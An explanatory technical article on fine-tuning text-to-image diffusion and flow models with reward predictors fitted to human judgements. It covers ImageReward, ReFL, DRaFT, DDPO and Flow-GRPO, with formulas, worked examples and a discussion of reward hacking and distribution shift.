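# Training image generators with a reward predictor learned from human judgements

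## How human judgements of images become a training signal

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It first learns from a very large collection of captioned images. It can then draw almost anything, but often with flaws people dislike, such as fused limbs, three dogs instead of the four in the prompt, or a watercolour that looks like a photograph. One remedy is to train the generator further on human judgements. People judge some of its images, and developers fit a second model, the reward predictor, to those judgements so that it scores any new image roughly as people would. Developers then use these scores to guide the rest of the generator's training. Most papers call the predictor a reward model, because reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. They call the generator the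 policy.

The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward predictor to the answers while training the agent to maximise the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

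### Why neither a formula nor a crowd will do

A program can measure an image's brightness or count its colours, but nobody knows how to calculate from the pixels whether people will like it. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, state that no approximation of human aesthetic preference works without human input. Whether people like an image also depends on the prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, point out that adding a woman or some flowers to an Impressionist country road is a fair creative choice, while extra objects spoil a picture meant to be minimalist.

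The standard formulas for scoring generated images match human judgement poorly. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a human ranking of six generators with the ranking given by FID, a widely used measure of how far generated images lie, on average, from real ones. The rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CLIP score, which uses a network trained on captioned web images to measure how well a picture fits its prompt, reached 0.60. Neither correlation is precise, because six generators is a small sample and the FID figures came from a different set of prompts. A more basic problem with using FID as a training signal is that it describes a whole collection of images and cannot score a single one.

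A learned predictor scores the images during training, so people need to judge only enough images to fit it. Having people score every image would be too slow. At each training step, Ban and colleagues' generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images, and by step 150 it had made 172,800. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for a comparison. At four seconds an image, one person would need 77 minutes for a single step and 192 hours for all 150. A hired crew could do that once, but training would have to wait for them after every step, and developers repeat such runs many times to choose their settings. Careful judgement is also slower than four seconds suggests. Xu and colleagues spent two months collecting 136,892 compared pairs.

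### The loop, step by step

Most of the generators concerned are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. To train one, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with noise $x_1$. In the common flow version the mixture is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

with $t$ between 0 (all image) and 1 (all noise). The network sees the mixture and the caption and has to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$, which leads from image to noise; a classic diffusion model predicts the added noise instead. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions backwards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, worked with, takes 40 such steps by default. The training error is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one, and nothing in it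 measures whether anybody likes the result. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, give this as a main reason for adding a reward: a model trained only to reproduce its data stays bound to that data.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple version of the complete loop, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

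1. Generate images. The researchers wrote 2,700 short prompts that asked for a particular number, colour or background, such as "A dog on the moon", and had the generator make about 27,500 images.
2. Collect judgements. People saw three images for one prompt and marked each as good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. They marked 70% as good where the prompt specified a colour, but only 34% where it specified a number of objects.
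3. Fit the predictor. A small network took numerical summaries of the image and the prompt, which CLIP supplied, and put out a single number. The researchers adjusted the network until that number came close to 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones.
4. Score new images. The predictor could now score images that nobody had judged, and the researchers added 16,000 of these to the training set.
5. Update the generator. Each image counted towards the generator's training in proportion to its score, so that images like the high-scoring ones became more probable.

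The resulting generator matched its prompts better, by up to 47% in human evaluation, and its images looked slightly worse.

Lee and colleagues scored a fixed set of images. Under reinforcement learning, steps 4 and 5 repeat. The generator makes a new batch, the predictor scores it, and the update changes the generator before it makes the next batch. Each image, together with the denoising steps that produced it, is called a rollout. Ma and colleagues see the advantage in exploration, because reweighting a fixed set is poor at finding kinds of image that the set lacks. The update can take several forms, including policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of the denoising steps behind high-scoring rollouts, and reward backpropagation, which passes the gradient of the score back through the image into the generator. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the predictor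 and trains the generator directly on the judged pairs.

### What a judgement contains

In a comparison, a rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. This is easy for the rater, but it gives the predictor only the order of the two images, and both may be bad. A ranking extends this to several images. Xu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of $k$ images without ties contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine images yield 36. This uses the rater's time efficiently, though the 36 comparisons all come from one person's ordering and carry less information than 36 separate opinions would.

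Raters can give each image an absolute score, such as 1 to 5, or simply good or bad. Ratings can show that every image for a prompt failed, which comparisons can't. However, raters have to apply the scale consistently, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Lee and colleagues chose good-or-bad ratings because images for a prompt like "Five white dogs in the city" could clearly be judged that way, and they expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts.

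Both forms apply to the image as a whole. If a portrait gets 2 out of 5 because of a six-fingered hand, the predictor needs many such portraits to learn that hands lowered the score. A rater who marks the hand supplies the location directly. Developers store these marks as a mask, which is a selection of pixels, and can train a predictor to output a heatmap, which gives every pixel a value such as how likely people are to find fault there.

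People also react without meaning to give feedback. Jaques and colleagues used webcams to record viewers' faces as they looked at machine-made sketches. In a pilot with seven viewers, the contentment that software detected in a viewer's face correlated at 0.58 with that viewer's rating of the sketch. These reactions take no effort and provide a graded signal for fitting a predictor, but the signal is quite noisy. Viewers smiled at the idea of a machine drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble.

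### From judgements to scores

Call the predictor's scores for two images of the same prompt $s_A$ and $s_B$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, turns them into the probability that a person prefers image A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If two images have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.5. If the first scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability rises to about 0.69. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

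To fit the predictor, developers need a number that says how badly it did on each comparison. They take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the person chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the person chose B, which the predictor gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training changes the predictor's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. For each comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a size of one minus the probability given to the actual choice. This is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the comparisons that the predictor got wrong change it most.

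Raters sometimes judge two images equally good, and sometimes pick the wrong one by mistake. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together. They also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. If a rater mistakenly picks the image that the predictor has scored six points lower, the loss is about 3.0 with this assumption and about 6.0 under the plain formula, so the mistake distorts training less.

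The formula uses only the difference $s_A - s_B$. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the general rule that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a negative score does not mean a bad image. The size of the difference is meaningful, since 0.8 always corresponds to a probability of 69%.

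Raters compare images made for the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and still fit the data equally well. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine whether a landscape scored 0.9 is better than a portrait scored 0.5. Reinforcement learning methods usually address this by comparing a rollout only with others for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues subtract the group's average score from each rollout's score and divide by the group's spread. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is unaffected by any constant added to all the scores for a prompt.

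For ratings the usual loss is the squared error,

$$L = (y - s)^2,$$

where $y$ is the person's rating and $s$ the predictor's score. With good coded as 1 and bad as 0, a good image that the predictor scores at 0.7 costs 0.09, and one that it scores at 0.2 costs 0.64. Here the zero point is fixed, because the raters' scale fixes it, and it is only as steady as their use of that scale.

Either way, the predictor gives each image a single score, which can hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters always prefer a watercolour to a photograph and the other half always prefer the photograph, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the two images equal scores, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

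### Rewards that are not learned from human judgement

Reinforcement learning can use a numerical reward from any source, and several common rewards resemble reward predictors but are not. In *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) sort rewards by whether they are meant to imitate a body of examples, maximise something measurable, or capture qualities that people recognise but cannot easily quantify.

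A discriminator is a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Using it as a reward trains the generator to imitate real images, because the reward is high when an image passes for real. The reward doesn't depend on whether people like the image, so a dull, badly framed snapshot would score very well.

Hand-written formulas and object detectors can score the measurable properties of an image. Liu and colleagues used both on the same generator. For prompts that asked for a sign with certain words, they set the reward to $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the smallest number of character edits that turns the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN gets 0.75. This reward ignores appearance, so an ugly sign with the right letters gets 1. For prompts that asked for a number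 of objects, a detector counted them, and the reward was $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so three giraffes instead of four also get 0.75. The detector is a neural network that also depends on human labels, but the people who label its training images only have to record what is in each picture and where, not judge how good the picture is.

In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a reward predictor fitted to a large set of human comparisons. If tastes changed and raters judged the same images again, a refitted PickScore would give different scores, while the edit distance and the giraffe count would not change. This dependence on people is the reason for using a predictor, but Franceschelli and Musolesi list its drawbacks: judgements are expensive, and raters may disagree, misbehave or be biased.

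### Reward hacking and distribution shift

Reward hacking occurs when the generator raises its score while its images get no better, or get worse, by human judgement. In an example from Ban and colleagues, the prompt asked for no text, but the trained generator put garbled lettering on a napkin. They had noticed that some reward predictors encourage such lettering. Reward hacking requires no plan. Among the two dozen images for a prompt, the one with the highest score is likely to be somewhat better than the rest and also somewhat overrated, and the update makes both the improvement and the overrated feature more common. Over many steps, the overrated feature can spread to prompts where it doesn't belong. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety as reward hacking. In one of their runs, different random starts led to nearly identical pictures, which a predictor that looks at one image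 at a time cannot penalise.

Distribution shift occurs when the images being scored differ from those the predictor was fitted on. For example, a predictor fitted only to judgements of pictures like "Two blue dogs in the forest" will still score oil paintings of sunflowers, but those scores won't be based on human judgements of anything similar. A wider range of prompts helps with this case, but it helps less with the shift caused by training, because every update changes the generator and so changes the images it makes. Even a predictor that agreed closely with people at the start can end up scoring pictures unlike any that people judged.

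Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning and didn't update the predictor afterwards. The predictor had captured only part of the goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys. They concluded that people should keep judging while the agent trains. Work on image generators has often used a predictor that stays fixed after the first round of judgements, and Ma and colleagues identify this as a source of reward hacking.

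## ImageReward: fitting a predictor to ranked images

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released ImageReward in April 2023 and described it as the first general-purpose reward predictor for text-to-image generation. Two months earlier, Lee and colleagues had collected human judgements, trained a reward predictor on them and used it to train a generator, but on a much narrower problem. ImageReward followed the same broad steps but changed the prompts, the raters' task, the predictor and how its scores were used to train the generator.

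### The forerunner: good or bad

Lee and colleagues built their prompts from 25 objects, nine colours, six numbers and eight backgrounds. Two raters labelled the 27,528 images good or bad and skipped the 5% that were hard to judge.

A predictor fitted to so few kinds of prompt may learn what a good dog looks like and ignore the colour in the prompt. The researchers took each image marked good, made up false prompts for it (such as "Green dog" for a red dog), and trained the predictor to give the image a higher score with its true prompt than with the false ones. This required no extra human labels and made the predictor more accurate. On prompts with new objects, it picked the image people preferred about 80% of the time.

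They then trained the generator to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,z)\,\ln p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x\mid z)\big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $z$ its prompt, $r$ the predicted score and $p_\theta$ the probability that the generator gives the image. In the first term, an image with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second term is ordinary training on 625,000 captioned images from the web, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

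The second term mattered a lot for realism. The original generator had an FID of 14.0, where lower means closer to real images. Training on the human-labelled images alone raised it to 26.6. Adding the 16,000 unlabelled images brought it down to 21.0, and adding the web images brought it to 16.8 without lowering the average predicted score. Some images were still oversaturated or had duplicated objects. Lee and colleagues suspected that the raters had approved similar oversaturated images, and recommended asking raters to look for more kinds of fault.

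### Prompts, ratings and rankings

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, together with the resulting images. To avoid the many near-copies that a random sample would have contained, they turned each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. They then selected prompts one at a time, using a score based on how many of a prompt's neighbours were still unselected. This gave 10,000 prompts, of which 8,878 remained after they discarded invalid annotations. More than a third of the remaining prompts were for images of people.

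An annotation company supplied the raters, who had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers. Inspectors checked their work. For each prompt, a rater went through three stages:

1. Assign the prompt to a category, and flag it if it was unclear or offensive.
2. Rate each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, for fidelity (whether things had their proper shape) and overall, and tick any specific problems. Raters found malformed bodies in about 21% of images.
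3. Rank the images by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software refused a ranking that contradicted the rater's own scores.

Raters had written instructions for resolving many conflicts. A unicorn with two horns counted as a fidelity error, and so did a person eating noodles by hand. In most cases fidelity and harmlessness outranked the match to the prompt, so a well-drawn picture that missed a detail should rank above one that matched the prompt but showed a mangled body. Raters could reverse this order if one image matched the prompt clearly better and its other faults were slight. Nudity was acceptable where the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. The comparisons therefore reflect the researchers' policy as well as the raters' taste, and the predictor learned both, along with demographic and attractiveness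 biases.

Even with training and instructions, raters often disagreed. On a separate set of 778 image pairs, two raters chose the same image 65.3% of the time, as did a rater and a researcher. Two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. Most of the noise seems to come from individuals, since the majority choice of several raters matched a researcher's 73.4% of the time. But only one person ranked the images for each prompt in the training data, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

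### From rankings to a predictor

Ties reduce the number of comparisons a ranking yields. Suppose a rater puts image A first, B and C together in the second slot, and D third. This yields five comparisons: A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. The tie between B and C yields none. Because a slot held at most two images, a ranking of nine had to contain four ties, which left 32 of a possible 36 comparisons. The 136,892 comparisons amount to about 15 per prompt.

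Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each comparison. The project page of Xu and colleagues gives the finished predictor's scores for four images for a prompt about a painting of the ocean: 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that about 58% of people would prefer the first image to the second, and about 93% would prefer it to the last.

The predictor starts from BLIP, a model already trained on images and captions. CLIP encodes the image and the prompt separately and compares them at the end, while BLIP's text encoder also takes in image features as it processes the prompt, through cross-attention. This should make it easier to check whether the right object has the right colour. A small network on top turns the result into a single score. The BLIP version reached 63.1% accuracy when fitted to only 1,000 prompts, about the same as a CLIP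 version fitted to 8,000 (63.0%). With 8,000 prompts, the BLIP version reached 65.1%.

The main difficulty was overfitting. The predictor quickly began to memorise its training comparisons, which made it worse on new ones. Xu and colleagues therefore froze part of BLIP, so that training changed fewer parameters and preserved more of BLIP's general knowledge of images. They chose the settings by testing different combinations of learning rate, batch size and share of layers frozen on validation data. The best combination froze 70% of the transformer layers.

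### Accuracy in the 2023 tests

The test set had 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts that the predictor had not trained on. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a scorer gives the rater's preferred image the higher score. In a second test, raters chose the best of eight images for each of 371 prompts, and the table shows how often each scorer ranked that image first. The aesthetic score comes from a network that rates an image's beauty without using the prompt. HPS, like PickScore, is a reward predictor that another team fitted to human choices in the same year.

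| Scorer (2023 results) | Accuracy on pairs | Ranked the best of eight first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 12.5% |
| CLIP score | 54.8% | 27.2% |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4% | 30.7% |
| BLIP score | 57.8% | 30.7% |
| HPS | 60.8% | 39.9% |
| PickScore | 62.8% | 38.3% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 39.6% |

The test favored ImageReward over HPS and PickScore because the test prompts came from the same collection as ImageReward's training prompts, and raters followed the same instructions for both. The images date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of ImageReward's accuracy on images from 2026.

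Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any predictor can be, so ImageReward's 65% accuracy may be better than it looks. If people split 78 to 22 on every pair, two of them would agree about 66% of the time, close to the observed rate, and a predictor that always chose the majority's favorite would be right 78% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them would still agree about 66% of the time, but no predictor could be right more often than that. The true limit lies somewhere between 66% and 78%, so ImageReward may have been close to it or more than ten points short.

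Xu and colleagues also state that ImageReward outperforms CLIP by 38.6%. This number matches the win margin in a test where each scorer picked its top three from as many as 64 images and people ranked the picks. ImageReward's picks beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time and lost 30.7% of the time, a margin of 38.6 points. The figure is easy to misread as a difference in accuracy, which is about ten points on single pairs.

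### Reward Feedback Learning, step by step

A user can use such a predictor by generating 64 images and keeping the highest-scoring one, but each picture then takes 64 times as much computation. Xu and colleagues wanted a generator that makes good images on the first try. Reinforcement learning for language models relies on the probability that the model gave to its whole output, and they argued that diffusion models do not supply this probability for a finished image. Their method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), does not need it.

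The predictor was built for finished images, so its score for a half-denoised one means little. At any step, however, one can jump straight to the generator's current guess at the finished image. In the flow notation, where the network predicts the direction $v$ from image to noise, the guess is

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v.$$

Xu and colleagues scored these guesses throughout runs of 40 denoising steps. For the first 15 steps every guess scored low, whatever the final image looked like. Between steps 15 and 30, some of the good images began to stand out. After step 30, the scores generally separated the good images from the bad. ReFL therefore uses the score of a guess from the last ten steps:

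1. Start from noise and run the generator on a prompt up to a randomly chosen point in the last ten steps. Do not store the intermediate values that a gradient calculation would need.
2. Run the network once more, this time storing those values, and jump to the guess $\hat{x}_0$.
3. Turn the guess into pixels and score it with ImageReward, whose parameters stay fixed.
4. Calculate how the score would change with each pixel, and how each pixel would change with the generator's parameters.
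5. Adjust those parameters slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Step 4 is an application of the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor comes from the predictor. If a brighter sky would raise the score, this factor is positive for the sky's pixels. The second factor comes from the generator and translates the desired change in pixels into a change in parameters. Since all 40 steps use the same parameters, the update also affects the early steps, even though no gradient passed through them.

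On its own, this procedure quickly overfits the generator to the predictor. Each round of training therefore includes a second update with the generator's original pre-training loss, the error in removing noise from real captioned images. If the generator drifts towards pictures that score well but look unnatural, it becomes worse at denoising real images, and the second update corrects the drift. Each batch held 64 real images, drawn from a 625,000-image subset of web data, and 64 prompts for the reward. Xu and colleagues also multiplied the reward loss by 0.001 to keep its influence small.

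### What people thought of the results

Human evaluators ranked images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from several trained versions of it. The project page of Xu and colleagues reports that ReFL had a win rate of 58.4% over the original model. The detailed results are 58.8% on 466 prompts from real users and 58.5% on 90 prompts designed to be difficult. This is a moderate gain, since 50% would mean no difference.

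The other training methods also used ImageReward's scores but did worse. Lee and colleagues' weighting won only 39.5% of its comparisons with the untuned model on the real users' prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which lie between 0 and 1. A bad image gets a small weight, but the generator still learns to imitate it, whereas ReFL's gradient can push the generator away from it. Another method, RAFT, repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images. Its win rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues, who invented ReFL, ran every method with the same short schedule, so the other methods might have done better with settings of their own.

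The researchers also trained the generator by ReFL with each of three predictors. The win rates on real users' prompts were 52.9% with HPS, 56.9% with PickScore and 58.4% with ImageReward, the same order as the predictors' accuracy on pairs. Three predictors are too few to establish a rule, and the people who judged the images followed ImageReward's own criteria.

Using ImageReward to select images still worked better than using it to train the generator. The best of 64 images from the untuned generator, as chosen by ImageReward, won 73.3% of its comparisons with an ordinary image, while images from the generator trained with ReFL won 58.4% in the same evaluation. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar gap in image quality when they compared their trained generator with the best four of 16 images from the original one, as chosen by their predictor. By a two-thirds vote, the trained generator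 won on image quality in 3% of cases and lost in 20%, though it won on match to the prompt in 20% and lost in 10%.

### Reward backpropagation and DRaFT

ReFL is a form of reward backpropagation, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It needs a score with a usable gradient, which shows from a single image how every pixel should change. Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself, so it can also use scores without a usable gradient, such as a count of wrong letters on a sign. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless counts ReFL as online reinforcement learning, while *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate families.

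DRaFT is in the same family as ReFL. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) ran the generator to the end, scored the finished image and passed the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) groups DRaFT with a similar method, AlignProp. Going back through every step takes a lot of memory or recomputation, and the gradient tends to explode because each step multiplies it by another factor. A factor of 1.2 per step would enlarge it about 9,000 times over 50 steps.

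Backpropagating through fewer steps worked better. With HPSv2, a successor to HPS, as the reward, the untuned generator's average score was 0.270. Backpropagating through all 50 steps raised it to 0.303, and backpropagating through only the last step raised it to 0.347, slightly above ReFL's 0.343. Xu and colleagues, however, found that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, so they chose a random late step. The difference may be because Clark and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, but neither team tested this.

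Using reward backpropagation, Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an early reinforcement learning method did. But the generator learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes just as quickly. It eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring pictures, and it added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The best remedy they found was to shrink the added weights after training, which moves the generator partway back to the original.

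Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on late steps. Early steps set the layout of the picture and late ones refine colour and texture, so training only on late steps can easily raise the score through colour changes that the predictor rewards. They report that ImageReward gives higher scores to images with overexposed areas. They also applied ReFL to FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a version of HPSv2 as the reward. The average scores from four predictors rose, but the share of images that human judges rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. Shen and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had written their own version of ReFL, so its settings may not have been ideal.

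ReFL is still in use. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for putting particular subjects into new pictures, uses ReFL's single-step form because that form is stable and needs little memory on large generators. Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with ReFL. The trained model scored higher on all five predictors they used and better matched prompts about objects, counts and colours. But they did not use human judges, and the predictors' scores had also risen in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

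## DDPO and Flow-GRPO: updating the generator from a score

Unlike ReFL, reinforcement learning needs only a score from the predictor, not a gradient. But the predictor scores only the finished image, after the generator has made dozens of predictions, so the score does not show which of them helped.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied an early solution, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Flow-GRPO brought a similar approach to flow models in 2025.

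### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues treat image generation as a sequence of decisions with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the generator takes the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised image, and produces a slightly cleaner image. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the finished image, so the rewards for the whole run add up to that score.

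Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of what the generator did, so they need to know that probability. For a finished image it is very hard to compute, because countless paths lead from noise to the same picture. For a single step it is easy. In the usual sampler for diffusion models, the network computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ and the sampler adds random noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$. The next image then follows a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability is

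$$\ln p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $t$ counts the steps down to zero. A step is more probable the closer it lands to the mean.

Suppose that for one of the many numbers that make up the image, the network's mean was 0.50 and the random noise moved the result to 0.53. If the finished picture scores above average, the update moves the mean a little towards 0.53. If the picture scores below average, the update moves the mean away from it. The same happens to every number at each of the 50 steps. The gradient that does this is

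$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big],$$

where $r(x_0,c)$ is the score of the finished image $x_0$.

One picture is poor evidence about any single step, since a good picture can include steps that made it worse. Over many pictures, a helpful change occurs more often in the high-scoring ones, so the updates favoring it add up. Changes that make no difference occur equally often in good and bad pictures, so the updates for and against them tend to cancel. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round. They also subtracted the prompt's running average score from each image's score and divided by the running spread, so that images for an easy prompt did not all count as successes.

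### Limiting each update

Making images is expensive, so Black and colleagues used each batch for four updates, with a quarter of the images in each. After the first update, the generator is no longer quite the one that made the images. They corrected for this with the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

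and maximised

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the normalised score, or advantage, and clip replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. If a step belongs to a good image, the update gains nothing from making it more than 0.01% more probable than before. If it belongs to a bad image, the update gains nothing from making it more than 0.01% less probable.

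Clipping matters only when the generator is updated several times on the same batch. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if a generator trains only on images from its current version, the ratio is always 1, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

### DDPO and the LAION aesthetic predictor

For a reward based on human judgement, Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model fitted on CLIP embeddings to predict 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Most of the highest-rated images were artworks. The prompts used to train the generator named 45 common animals.

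The score rose, and the generator's images of animals changed from photographs to drawings. This follows from the ratings, because if people gave artworks the top marks, turning a photograph into a drawing is an effective way to raise the score. A user who wanted a photograph would see the change as a fault. The same change appeared in images of animals outside the training prompts and, less strongly, in images of objects such as toasters and chairs.

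Black and colleagues compared DDPO with repeated rounds of score-weighted training, which trains the generator to imitate whole images in proportion to their scores. DDPO reached higher scores for the same number of scored images on the aesthetic task and on two tasks based on file size. They also varied how often the weighted method generated new images, but it never matched DDPO.

Black and colleagues leave over-optimisation, training for a score until the images get worse, to future work, but their appendices contain some evidence of it. When they rewarded images for having large compressed files, the generator ended up producing noise. In another run, they trained on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked the results with the aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They described the decline as neither severe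 nor unreasonably fast, and the images still looked good at 20,000.

The example pictures in the DDPO paper come from a hand-picked version of each generator, the last one before it began to deteriorate. They therefore show what DDPO can do if a person decides when to stop training.

### How Flow-GRPO makes a flow model random

A flow model normally adds no noise between steps. It follows the predicted direction $v_\theta$ from noise to image, so the starting noise determines the whole picture. Each step has only one possible outcome, and the Gaussian formula above can't be used because $\sigma_t$ is zero. There are other ways to calculate the probabilities, but Liu and colleagues judged that they require too much computation. Deterministic sampling also limits exploration, since only the starting noise varies.

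Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step and changes the rest of the step to compensate. With $t$ again running from 1 (all noise) to 0 (all image) and a step of size $h$, the rule is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the terms in $\sigma_t$, this is the ordinary deterministic step. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ equals the network's estimate of the noise in the image, as one can check by inserting $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$ and $v_\theta=x_1-x_0$. The sampler thus removes a little extra of the estimated noise and adds new noise in its place. In the exact mathematics, with infinitely small steps, the images at each noise level have the same distribution as before. But each step now has a Gaussian probability, and a DDPO-style update can raise or lower it.

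The noise size is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. Liu and colleagues tried several values of $a$ on the text-rendering task. At 0.1, the generator explored too little and improved slowly. At 0.7, it improved quickly, and 1.0 brought no further gain. Larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Flow-GRPO also found that training images don't have to look good. Using ten denoising steps during training instead of 40 made colours drift and blurred fine detail, but training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. Reducing the number to five did not reliably save more time. The update depends only on which images for a prompt are better than the others, and rough versions seem to be enough to judge that. The model still uses all 40 steps when it generates images for users.

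### Group advantages: a worked example

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method from the training of language models. Flow-GRPO generates a group of 24 images for each prompt, and the advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of images in the group and std is their standard deviation, or spread.

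In a group of four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224. The worst image gets an advantage of $-0.3/0.224$, or about −1.34, and the other three get −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

If the scores are instead 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the differences are twenty times smaller. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update to the generator is just as strong, although people might see no difference between the four pictures.

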